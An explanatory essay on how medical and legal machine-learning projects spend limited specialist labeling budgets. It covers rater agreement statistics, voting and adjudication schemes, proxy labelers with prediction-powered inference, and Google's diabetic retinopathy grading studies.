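# Budgeting scarce specialist annotators in medical and legal machine learning

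## Why specialist labels are scarce and how projects stretch them

Machine-learning systems for medicine and law mostly learn from examples that people have judged. A *label* is a judgment attached to an item, such as a diagnosis for a scan or "relevant" for a document. The person who gives it is an *annotator*, or a *rater* when the judgment is a score. Many items need a doctor or lawyer to judge them, and few doctors and lawyers have time to spare. A project's *label budget*, the money or specialist hours available for labeling, therefore limits both what a system can learn and how well anyone can test it.

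### From photograph to trained model

A photograph of the back of the eye can show early signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel et al., 2021) describes a team that collected labels on such photographs to train a model of glaucoma risk. For each photograph, an annotator with written guidelines answered 11 questions about separate features of the optic nerve head, where the nerve leaves the eye. The annotator then labeled the photograph with an overall risk level on a four-point scale.

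Several annotators labeled the same photograph, and their answers often differed. A project in this position has to settle on one answer. It can take the *majority vote*, the label most raters gave independently, or use *adjudication*, in which the raters discuss the case or a more senior rater decides.

Software then trains the model by running the photograph through it, comparing the output with the label and shifting the model's parameters slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this over a large collection, often tens of thousands of examples for medical images. Developers divide the collection beforehand into three sets. The model learns from the *training set*, and developers use the *tuning set* to choose the model's settings, such as how long to train. They keep the *test set* back until the end to measure the finished model, because a model can do well on photographs it has already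 seen by memorizing them. Medical writers use these names inconsistently. *A Radiologist's Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs*, an account of several labeling projects, uses "validation" for the data that test a trained model, while many machine-learning papers use it for the tuning set.

The *reference standard* is the set of labels that count as correct in the test. A mistake in it marks a right answer wrong, or the reverse, and nobody can tell from the final score. One wrong training label does little harm among thousands, so it makes sense to spend more specialist time per item on the test set than on the training set.

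### Why a crowd cannot replace the specialist

For ordinary photographs, developers often buy labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks without special training. Because any one worker may be careless, the developer collects several answers and takes the majority. This works as long as the workers' mistakes are independent of one another. When most workers lack the knowledge a question requires, they tend to make the same mistake, so collecting more answers adds little. Freeman and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that agreement among workers reflects what they commonly know, which may not be the correct answer. They also cite a review of 57 papers in which non-experts labeled medical images of the brain, eye, lung, breast and heart. The review suggested that several of the tasks might not suit a crowd.

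Law has the same difficulty. William Falcon, head of the AI development company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2024) that anything high-stakes needs expert labels, and called the result "a crazy use of legal hours." Medicine also has a regulatory reason to use experts. *A Radiologist's Perspective* advises that a qualified physician should sign off on all annotations to meet US Food and Drug Administration standards.

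Specialists do not always produce the best labels, though. The best performer on the glaucoma project was an optometrist. A clinical specialist on the team told Freeman and colleagues that people outside a field tend to follow the guidelines, while experts disregard them and rely on their gut. This is one anecdote from one project, but it suggests that some of what a specialist contributes can be written down and handed to a cheaper annotator, which matters for any plan to save specialist hours.

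### Why specialists disagree

In the glaucoma data, the annotators all agreed that one case showed no disease and that another was at high risk, but they gave a third case all four possible risk levels. The teams that Freeman and colleagues interviewed attributed such disagreements to several causes, including differences in doctors' training and in how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. Some doctors lean toward *sensitivity*, catching every diseased patient even if that means more false alarms. Others lean toward *specificity*, avoiding false alarms even if that means missing some cases. Both habits make sense in a clinic, since a doctor who screens the public wants few misses and one who decides on surgery wants few false positives. In a shared labeling project, however, these doctors can give the same photograph different labels.

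Unclear instructions sometimes waste specialist labels. On one pathology project, half the annotators read a question one way and half another, and the program manager considered at least half the data set useless.

Doctors also label without most of the information they normally rely on. An eye specialist in a clinic has the patient's age, family history, eye pressure, visual field tests and records of earlier visits, while an annotator has only one picture.

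### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose two eye doctors, A and B, each sort the same 100 photographs into "refer" and "do not refer":

| | B: refer | B: do not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: do not refer | 10 | 70 | 80 |
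| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 photographs, so the agreement rate is 0.80. But two people who never looked at the photographs, and each said "refer" at random a fifth of the time, would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. *Kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

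A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value here fits the table's results on the cases that matter, since both doctors flagged only 10 of the 30 photographs that at least one of them flagged. If each doctor had flagged half the photographs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. So kappa depends on how common the condition is, and comparing kappas from two groups of patients can mislead.

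Krippendorff's alpha, which some imaging teams use, is based on the same idea. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right.

### How imaging teams control quality

Freeman and colleagues at Google Health interviewed twelve people for an hour each: six program managers, four clinical specialists, a software engineer and a user-experience researcher. Their projects covered ophthalmology, radiology, pathology and dermatology. All twelve came from one organization, and the interviewers did not test whether the practices described produced better models. The interviews are best read as a record of the practices one experienced employer adopted after things had gone wrong.

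Most of the effort came before large-scale labeling began. An engineer and a clinical specialist usually drafted the task together, and small wording choices mattered. A radiology specialist warned that asking annotators how confident they are that a condition may be present adds unpredictable noise. When the aim is to miss nothing, the specialist preferred to ask whether the condition can be ruled out. Another team replaced a yes-or-no question with graded options because annotators could not answer it from a single image. The guidelines for these tasks ran from two to 87 pages.

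The teams then ran pilots. In dermatology, a small group labeled a sample and the team computed Krippendorff's alpha. If alpha fell below a threshold, the team found the cases with the most disagreement, asked the annotators how they had read the question, rewrote the guidelines and ran another round of the same size. The guidelines were final once a round met the threshold. The teams treated low agreement as a fault in the instructions rather than first looking for bad annotators. That seems sensible with doctors, but higher agreement does not guarantee more accurate labels. For example, a rule that every borderline case counts as "low risk" would raise agreement whether or not those patients later fell ill.

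New annotators then labeled a small set of cases with known answers. They saw their mistakes immediately, with explanations, and retook the test until they scored 100%. Some teams added a quiz on the guidelines to catch specialists who had not read them.

Only one of the four teams kept checking its annotators automatically after launch, by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work. This caught an annotator who worked far faster than the others and marked almost every case as healthy. The annotator's accuracy was not far below anyone else's, because disease was rare. If 5 images in 100 show disease, someone who calls all of them healthy is right 95% of the time. The check exposed the problem because the annotator's sensitivity was close to zero. The other teams relied on spot checks, mostly because a suitable set of known answers was hard or expensive to get, and Freeman and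 colleagues concede that those teams may have had the same problem without seeing it. I think skipping the automatic checks is a false saving for budgets of any size, since every label from such an annotator costs full price and is worth nothing.

### What an hour costs, and what a label costs

Most public prices come from companies that recruit professionals for AI laboratories. In November 2025 Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing sometimes paid bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. Two months later Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*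 (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. An August listing on OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) page offers $140 to $400 an hour and requires an active US law license.

Top rates for doctors are similar. According to a Financial Times profile of Mercor, as summarized by Ben's Bites, radiologists earned up to $375 an hour, the average across all fields was $95, and Mercor paid some 30,000 experts a total of about $2 million a day. At $95 an hour, that is roughly 21,000 hours a day, or about 40 minutes per expert, so these are professionals fitting a little labeling around other work.

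Typical rates are well below the headline figures and vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of rates advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026, found platform medians from $37 to $180 an hour in medicine and nursing and from $20 to $141 in law. Part of the spread arises because the count includes nurses as well as doctors and many countries as well as the United States. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* reports figures from the staffing company HireArt of $12.50 to $15.50 an hour for entry-level generalists in the US and $60 to more than $180 for medical experts.

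An hourly rate becomes a cost per label through two more numbers, the minutes each item takes and the number of annotators who see it:

cost per item = hourly rate × (minutes per item / 60) × annotators per item

A doctor paid $180 an hour who needs one minute per photograph costs $3 per label. Three doctors per photograph cost $9, or $90,000 for 10,000 photographs. A lawyer paid $150 an hour who needs two hours for a long contract costs $300 per contract. These times are illustrative, but the CUAD paper uses similar arithmetic to estimate the value of its labeled commercial contracts. Forty specialist hours spent on guidelines and pilots, at $180 an hour, add $7,200. That is 72 cents per photograph over 10,000 photographs and $7.20 over 1,000, so preparation adds more to the cost of each label in small projects.

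Some labels take far more than a minute. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, an early 2026 CNN story by Hadas Gold, follows Alice Chiao, a physician who formerly taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers for Mercor. Mercor's experts score answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, which they draw up after consulting other experts in their field, so the scores require expert time beyond the grading itself.

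### Four ways to stretch a budget

The simplest way to save specialists' time is to ask them for fewer or simpler labels. *A Radiologist's Perspective* recommends listing the smallest set of body structures that the planned product needs, because each extra structure adds annotation time. For example, a program that estimates the age of a fetus needs only the structures that doctors measure for that purpose. Tracing the exact outline of an organ also takes much longer than drawing a box around it or tagging the image. However, fewer or simpler labels provide less information. The 11 questions on the glaucoma task slowed annotators down, but they let the team see which features went with high risk, which a single overall grade would not have shown.

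In *partial expert review*, specialists check only some of the items and the rest keep cheaper labels. Suppose a generalist at $15 an hour labels 10,000 photographs at one a minute, for $2,500, and a doctor at $180 an hour rechecks 2,000 of them at the same speed, for $6,000. The total is $8,500, whereas having the doctor label everything once would cost $30,000. The other 8,000 photographs keep any mistakes the generalist made, so the accuracy of the final labels depends heavily on which 2,000 the doctor sees. Choosing them by a score or a disagreement is called *routing*. There are also formulas for dividing a fixed budget between labeling more items and checking more labels.

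Projects that want several specialists' opinions can pay for adjudication only where raters disagree. Two doctors label each photograph independently, and a third sees only those on which they differ. If the first two agree on 80%, the 10,000 photographs need 20,000 initial readings and 2,000 third readings, which cost $66,000 at $3 each, instead of $90,000 for three readings of everything. This loses nothing compared with a three-person majority vote, because the third rater cannot change the result once two have agreed. Resolving disagreements by discussion costs more than a third reading, since it occupies several doctors at once. The scheme cannot catch an error that both doctors make, because no one else reviews the photographs on which they agree.

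A *proxy labeler* is a cheaper substitute for the specialist, such as a junior, a program that extracts diagnoses from doctors' existing reports, or a language model that applies a rubric. The optometrist on the glaucoma project is an encouraging example, and Freeman and colleagues cite studies in which feedback from specialists helped non-specialists label medical images better. A tired doctor makes scattered mistakes that partly cancel out in training, but a program or language model tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar item, and a model trained on its labels can learn the mistake as medical fact. A project that uses a proxy still needs specialists to label a sample, at least to find out how often and on which items the proxy is wrong.

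Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, face the same problem when they rate research proposals and arguments. Few people can judge such work, those few often disagree, and rating takes time away from their own research.

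## The arithmetic of dividing a label budget

Before paying for any labels, a project can estimate what it would gain from each way of stretching its budget. The estimate requires a few numbers, such as a rater's accuracy, the cost of a label and how closely a proxy labeler's answers match the specialist's. It also depends on whether raters make the same mistakes and whether the labels will train a model or test one.

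### How many raters per item

Suppose three doctors each look at a photograph and choose between two labels, "disease" and "no disease". Each doctor is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one doctor's mistake on a photograph makes a colleague's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.85³ + 3 × (0.85² × 0.15) = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

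If doctors label a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 85% of the time, taking the majority vote of three readings instead of relying on one cuts the error rate from 15% to 6.1%. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula for any odd number of raters. With five such doctors, the majority is right 97.3% of the time, so the fourth and fifth readings remove only 3.4 points of error, compared with 8.9 for the second and third. If raters are right less than half the time, voting makes the labels worse.

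Calling the third doctor only when the first two differ gives the same labels as having all three read every photograph, with about a quarter fewer readings. The first two differ on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of photographs, so the average is 2.26 readings per photograph instead of 3. Similarly, a panel of five can stop as soon as three doctors agree, which lowers the average from 5 readings to 3.48.

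The remaining errors occur on the 2.25% of photographs (0.15²) where the first two doctors agree on the wrong label, and on another 3.8% where they disagree and the third doctor sides with the one who is wrong. Replacing the third doctor with a senior specialist who is never wrong would remove only the 3.8%.

A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. If the three doctors are right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 94.6% of the time, slightly less often than the best doctor alone, who costs a third as much.

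Independent errors matter more than any of these refinements. Suppose one photograph in ten has a feature that every doctor misreads, and each doctor is right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 85% of the time overall, but the three-way vote now reaches only 89.2%, and no panel of any size can pass 90%. Two doctors also disagree less often, on 9.4% of photographs instead of 25.5%, so their agreement rate looks better although the final labels are worse. Specialists who trained in the same way can easily share mistakes, as a panel of retina specialists did when grading diabetic eye disease.

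How many raters a test set needs depends on what the test is for. Developers often want to know only which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for this purpose once the budget is large enough. Label errors that are independent of the models' errors shrink the measured gap between the models by a factor of 2q − 1, where q is the share of labels that are right. With labels from one doctor, a true gap of 4 points shows up as 2.8 on average. A three-way vote raises that to 3.5, a gain of about 25%. Using the same readings to label three times as many photographs once each is much better, because it cuts the random error in the measured gap by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The third-reader scheme is also worse than single labels, because labeling more photographs with the same readings would cut the random error by a factor of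 √2.26, or 1.50.

Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at small budgets. The result can fail when label errors systematically favor the worse model, when voting helps the better one, or when unlabeled items are expensive.

Better labels matter more for reporting a model's accuracy than for choosing the better of two models. A model that is right 95% of the time appears to be right only 81.5% of the time when tested against one doctor's labels, because the test counts many of the doctor's mistakes as the model's. Tested against the three-way vote, it scores 89.5%. Adding more photographs will not move either figure toward 95%, so a company that has to report its model's accuracy to a regulator needs to improve its labels before collecting more.

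### Relabeling old items or labeling new ones

Training sets tolerate scattered mistakes better than test sets do. Sheng and colleagues measured this tolerance on 12 public datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated labelers who were right with a chosen probability, and trained decision trees, which classify an item through a sequence of simple tests. In both comparisons below, new items cost nothing beyond their labels.

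On a dataset of mushrooms, relabeling existing items worked better than labeling new ones when the labelers were right 60% of the time and the project already had 100 items, but worse when they were right 80% of the time and the project had only 50. A model that has seen few examples improves quickly with each new one. Later the improvement slows, and wrong labels then limit the model more than a shortage of items does.

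When unlabeled items are expensive, buying several labels per item can be better than buying single labels for more items. Sheng and colleagues also tested a case in which obtaining an item cost three times as much as labeling it. An item with one label then costs 4 units and an item with five labels costs 8, so five times the labels cost only twice as much. With labelers who were right 60% of the time, majority votes over five labels beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. A hospital with a large archive of eye photographs pays almost nothing for each additional photograph, but a pathology project that must prepare new tissue slides may be closer to the case Sheng and colleagues tested.

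Relabeling selected items usually works better than relabeling everything. Sheng and colleagues selected items with a score that combined how likely the majority label was to be wrong, given the votes so far, with how unsure a set of ten trained models was about the item. Average accuracy across the datasets was 79.5% with this score, against 73.7% when every item received extra labels in turn. Selecting the items with the most mixed votes did badly in the long run, because a few hard items absorbed most of the labels, while items on which the first labelers had all made the same mistake were never relabeled.

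*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes a strong case for labeling each item once. Its method trains a model on the raw labels, then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions. A worker who often disagrees with the model is probably careless, so the method gives that worker's labels less weight and trains the model again. Two rounds of training were enough. A project can therefore judge its workers without paying two of them to label the same item, if each worker labels enough items.

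For a fixed number of labels, Khetan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the model's extra error. When the dataset is large, the limit is proportional to

√k / (1 − 2β)

where k is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability that the method still gives to the wrong answer after seeing those k labels. More labels per item reduce β, but they also raise √k, because the same money now covers fewer items. For workers who are right 85% of the time the expression comes to 2.04 with one label, 2.15 with two and 2.19 with three, so one label is best. For workers who are right 70% of the time it falls from 6.25 with one label to 4.67 with three. The crossover is at 82.5%. Above that, if unlabeled items are cheap, labeling once is the better strategy.

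Comparing upper limits is only suggestive, and in the experiments single labels worked best even when workers were much less accurate. In one simulation, a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten categories, so only 28% of labels were correct on average. One label per item was still best. That setup favors the method, though, because random guessers are easy to spot, and doctors seldom divide into perfect labelers and guessers. Real crowd labels on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, are better evidence, and single labels also gave the best model for a fixed budget there.

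Khetan and colleagues do not really contradict Sheng and colleagues, whose decision trees treated every label as correct and whose simulated labelers were all equally good, so there were no bad workers to find. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Sheng and colleagues. They added controlled amounts of error to the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits and found that relabeling became more valuable than labeling new items as the errors increased.

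*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared several ways to spend 12,000 labels on language tasks with realistic crowd labels. Labeling 12,000 items once beat labeling 4,000 items three times for every model and task. The paper also tested labeling 10,000 items once, training a model, and buying two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose labels fit the model worst. This raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 81.6% on detecting offensive language, and from 58.7% to 59.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A method that adjusts for label errors without buying new labels did slightly better on both tasks, at 81.8% and 59.2%. Targeted relabeling looks safe, but its gains on these tasks were small.

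Projects can also let the number of labels vary from item to item. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule that stops buying labels for an item once confidence in the answer is high enough. With ten simulated labelers, the rule needed 2.75 labels per item to match what the next most efficient method achieved with 4.78. At those rates, a budget of 15,000 labels would cover about 5,450 items instead of 3,140.

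Projects often don't know whether their specialists are more than 82.5% accurate, because nobody has the true labels, but the rate at which specialists agree gives a rough indication. Two raters who choose between two labels, make independent mistakes and are each right 82.5% of the time will agree on about 71% of items. Sheng and colleagues quote a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. If those were two-way choices and the experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right at most about 77% of the time, which is low enough to make second labels worthwhile. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, so specialists who agree on 75% of items may still be less than 82.5% accurate.

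The same trade-off arises when a project chooses between a few good labels and many poor ones from a proxy. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), 2,818 training items with 20% of the labels wrong at random produced about as good a model as 1,098 clean ones. The ratio of 39% comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a good label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. Buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels was best above that. With a large budget, good labels alone can bring the model close to its best performance, so adding weak ones only adds errors.

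### Splitting money between experts and a proxy

Testing a system often means estimating an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that a physician would call safe. A proxy can label far more answers than the physician can, and the estimate can use both sets of labels.

Buying more proxy labels reduces random error but does not correct the proxy's bias. Suppose a language model labels 5 percentage points more of the answers safe than physicians would. At $0.05 a label, $10,000 buys 200,000 labels, and the random error of their average is about a tenth of a point. The estimate is still off by about 5 points, though its narrow margin of error makes it look trustworthy. If about half the answers are safe, a random sample of 100 physician labels also has a typical error of 5 points, so the 200,000 proxy labels give no more accurate an estimate.

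The remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the items that the proxy has labeled. Let the proxy label N items and the experts n of them, and let r be the correlation between the two kinds of label, which is 1 when one predicts the other perfectly along a straight line and 0 when it gives no such help. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. On the n items with both labels, fit a line that predicts the expert's label from the proxy's.
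2. Use the line to predict the expert's label on all N items, and average the predictions.
3. Add the average amount by which the predictions missed the expert's labels on the n items.

The third step removes the proxy's bias. The precision of the result follows from splitting each expert label into the part that the line predicts and the part left over. With the best-fitting line these parts are uncorrelated, and their shares of the labels' total variance σ² are r² and 1 − r². The estimate averages the predicted part over N items and the leftover part over only n, so

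variance = σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

If the proxy were perfect, only N would matter, and if it were useless, only n would. To find the best split, suppose an expert label costs c_e and a proxy label c_p. One more dollar spent on experts reduces the bracket by (1 − r²)/(n² × c_e), and one more spent on the proxy reduces it by r²/(N² × c_p). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Rearranging gives

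n/N = √[ (1 − r²)/r² × c_p/c_e ]

With $10,000, expert labels at $50, proxy labels at $0.05 and r = 0.9, the ratio of expert to proxy labels is √(0.19/0.81 × 0.001) = 0.0153. The budget then buys about 188 expert labels and 12,260 proxy labels. The variance is 0.19/188 + 0.81/12,260 = 0.00108, about the same as from 930 expert labels alone, which would cost more than $46,000. Expert labels still take 94% of the money because, although they only have to measure the variation that the proxy labels don't explain, each one costs a thousand times as much.

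| Correlation r | Proxy price | Expert labels | Proxy labels | Same precision as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no proxy | n/a | 200 | 0 | 200 expert labels |
| 0.9 | $0.05 | 188 | 12,260 | 930 expert labels |
| 0.71 | $0.05 | 194 | 6,130 | 376 expert labels |
| 0.2 | $0.05 | 199 | 1,280 | 206 expert labels |
| 0.9 | $5 | 121 | 790 | 385 expert labels |

When r is 0.2, the gain is about 3%, which hardly justifies setting up the proxy. The last row shows the effect of a more expensive proxy, such as a trainee who costs $5 an item. The benefit is less than half as large, even though the trainee follows the expert as closely as the cheap proxy did. A proxy is worth using only if r² is greater than c_p/(c_p + c_e), which requires r above about 0.03 for the $0.05 proxy and above 0.30 for the trainee.

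A correlation of 0.9 is a demanding standard. If the experts and the proxy each accept half the items, a correlation of 0.9 means they agree on 95% of them. At the same acceptance rates, 85% agreement gives a correlation of 0.7, and 60% gives 0.2. When one label is rare, the same agreement rate gives a lower correlation and a lower kappa.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the problem is inherent in one common use of proxies, having a language model judge whether another model's answers are right. The gain over expert labels alone cannot exceed 1/(1 − r²), however many proxy labels a project buys. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the gain is at most a factor of two. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge catches all ten mistakes but wrongly rejects ten correct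 answers. The judge is also 90% accurate, but half of its rejections are wrong. Here r² is 0.44, so the gain is at most a factor of 1.8.

On a large multiple-choice test and a set of chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the effective sample size more than doubled only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies they review rarely found gains above 50%. The twofold limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and a proxy can do better where checking is easy. Still, until a pilot shows otherwise, the row for r = 0.71 is a more sensible basis for planning than the row for 0.9, including for alignment researchers who want a language model to rate most of their proposals.

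### Prediction-powered inference and its variants

Machine-learning researchers know this approach as *prediction-powered inference*, a name that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Tijana Zrnic and three co-authors introduced in 2023. Their original estimator uses the proxy's labels without fitting a line, and can be less precise than expert labels alone if the proxy is poor. A later version adds the fitted slope, which in large samples makes it at least as precise as expert labels alone. Survey statisticians had both estimators much earlier. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) point out that the original is the difference estimator and that the later version corresponds to the regression estimator used in surveys. The second paper traces the difference estimator to 1976.

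The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the proxy is, and a bad proxy only makes it less precise. This holds only if the items the experts label are selected at random with known probabilities. If the experts choose the interesting cases themselves, the correction no longer applies. A project should also keep the correction sample separate from the labels it used to train or adjust the proxy, because the proxy will look better on items it has learned from and the correction will be too small.

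The experts' sample can still favor hard items, as long as the estimate compensates. If an item had a 10% chance of going to an expert, its correction counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar items the expert did not see. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best probabilities for a given budget, which are proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on each item, with a ceiling of 1. An item on which the proxy's typical error is twice as large should therefore go to an expert twice as often, and the most doubtful items should always go to an expert. If the proxy is equally reliable everywhere, this reduces to the square-root rule above.

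In their main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1. A small language model was the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the expert. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the active method needed about 40% of the budget required with expert labels alone, and about 50% on a version of the data that kept only the easiest and hardest comparisons. The team took the settings for these tests from comparisons between other models. For cases without such data, they had the stronger rater label the first 200 items to learn the settings, and the improvement was smaller. At $50 each, 200 labels would use up the whole $10,000 budget in the example above, so a small project would have to use a much rougher pilot.

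On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing hard items gained little over choosing at random because the proxy's uncertainty estimates predicted its mistakes poorly. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the true errors instead, the method did much better. For a first project, random selection at the square-root rate is the safer choice because it needs no uncertainty estimates and improved on expert labels alone in all their experiments.

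Newer variants relax the setup. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) contains a similar square-root rule for estimates about a particular kind of case rather than the whole population, with a small first stage to learn the variances before most of the budget is spent. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) covers choosing items either all at once or in batches, where early labels can inform later choices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the budget to several proxies at different prices, and the best mixture shifts from cheap proxies to accurate ones as the budget grows.

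A hospital or law firm may also have several tasks sharing one pool of expert hours. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) describes a method that gives more labels to tasks where the proxy is less reliable, estimating that reliability as labels arrive. Compared with an equal split, the method reached the same precision with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one test and up to 4.5% fewer in another. An equal split is a reasonable starting point when the tasks are similar.

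All these methods estimate averages and leave the proxy's individual labels uncorrected. A project that needs a reliable label on every item needs a different guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a way to send the proxy's uncertain items to experts so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the whole collection stays below a chosen limit. On a set of articles, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the proxy saved about 14% of the expert labels, and using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved about 8%. Sending each article to whichever model was more likely to label it correctly saved about 42%.

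## Diabetic eye disease: settling disagreements among specialists

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents most of the vision loss. Screening programs therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and have someone grade the pictures. The usual scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, which means new blood vessels have started to grow. Patients with moderate or worse disease are referred to an eye specialist. The earliest signs are microaneurysms, small bulges in the vessels that look like red dots and are easy to miss.

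Software can now do some of this grading. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* dates the first US clearance of such a system to 2018, after a trial with 900 patients. Google started collecting grades for its own system in 2015, and its researchers have described in unusual detail how they used specialists' time.

### Half a million grades

For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues paid 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs. Each photograph received three to seven grades. The doctors averaged 9,774 grades each, or about 528,000 in all, though half gave 2,021 or fewer and one gave 62,508. At the one minute per photograph and $180 an hour used in earlier examples, the grading would take about 8,800 hours and cost about $1.6 million.

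For the two test sets, the team chose the ophthalmologists who agreed most often with their own earlier grades. Eight of them graded each of the 9,963 photographs in one set, seven graded each of the 1,748 in the other, and the majority vote became the reference standard. Together, the test sets had 9% as many photographs as the development set but took 17% as many grades. The team measured the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model scored 0.991 and 0.990 on the two sets.

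Gulshan and colleagues also tested how many of those grades they had needed. They retrained the model on fewer photographs and found that its performance leveled off at around 60,000. Then they kept all the photographs but randomly discarded grades until each training photograph had only one, and the model did about as well as before. This fits Khetan and colleagues' argument for labeling each item once. But the team had far more than 60,000 photographs, so a project with a few thousand might still benefit from grading each one twice.

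Discarding grades from the tuning set had a very different effect. The team kept the model the same and discarded only the grades used to measure it. With one grade per tuning photograph instead of an average of 4.5, measured specificity fell by 36%. Specificity was measured at the threshold where the model catches 97% of diseased photographs, and a few wrong labels can lower it sharply. Suppose that 5% of the photographs a lone doctor marks as diseased are really healthy. To catch 97% of the marked photographs, the model has to flag some of those healthy ones, and a threshold low enough to do that will also flag many other healthy eyes.

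Gulshan and colleagues concluded that projects should spend extra grading on the tuning set, because it improves both the reference standard and the algorithm. Their experiment supports the claim about the reference standard, but it cannot show that the algorithm improves, because they used the same model throughout.

They also acknowledged that a majority vote leaves out subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss.

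### What three retina specialists found by talking

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much disease a vote among graders misses. Three retina specialists, who have training beyond general ophthalmology, each graded 1,958 test photographs alone. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, they agreed that 210 showed moderate or worse disease.

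| Who graded | Moderate-or-worse cases found | Healthy or mild cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| General ophthalmologists, singly | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority vote of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
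| Krause and colleagues' final model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The specialists' majority vote found about 88% of the cases, close to the 87% expected from three people with these individual rates and independent mistakes. The other 12%, 25 photographs, were found only in discussion, and the vote had recorded no retinopathy at all on 22 of them. Discussion changed 113 grades altogether, 97 of them toward more severe disease.

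The specialists rarely saw disease that wasn't there, but each of them missed some real disease. When only one of the three notices a lesion, the other two overrule that person in a vote, but in a discussion that person can show them where it is.

These figures have two biases. The panel discussed only the photographs it disagreed on, so a case that all three specialists missed counts as healthy, and the true detection rates could be lower than those in the table. The table also compares the specialists with their own consensus, which favors them over the general ophthalmologists. Specialist C came closest to the consensus, possibly because C graded most accurately or because C was the most persuasive in the discussions.

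A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the general ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus and noted a likely reason for each:

- The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms on 69 photographs (36%).
- On 39 (20%), the question was whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens. The vote had been too severe on 33 of these.
- On 30 (16%), the question was whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage, which can decide between mild and moderate.
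- On 26 (13%), the difference was over how extensive the lesions were.

The remaining 29 had various causes, most often a dispute over whether something was a hemorrhage at all.

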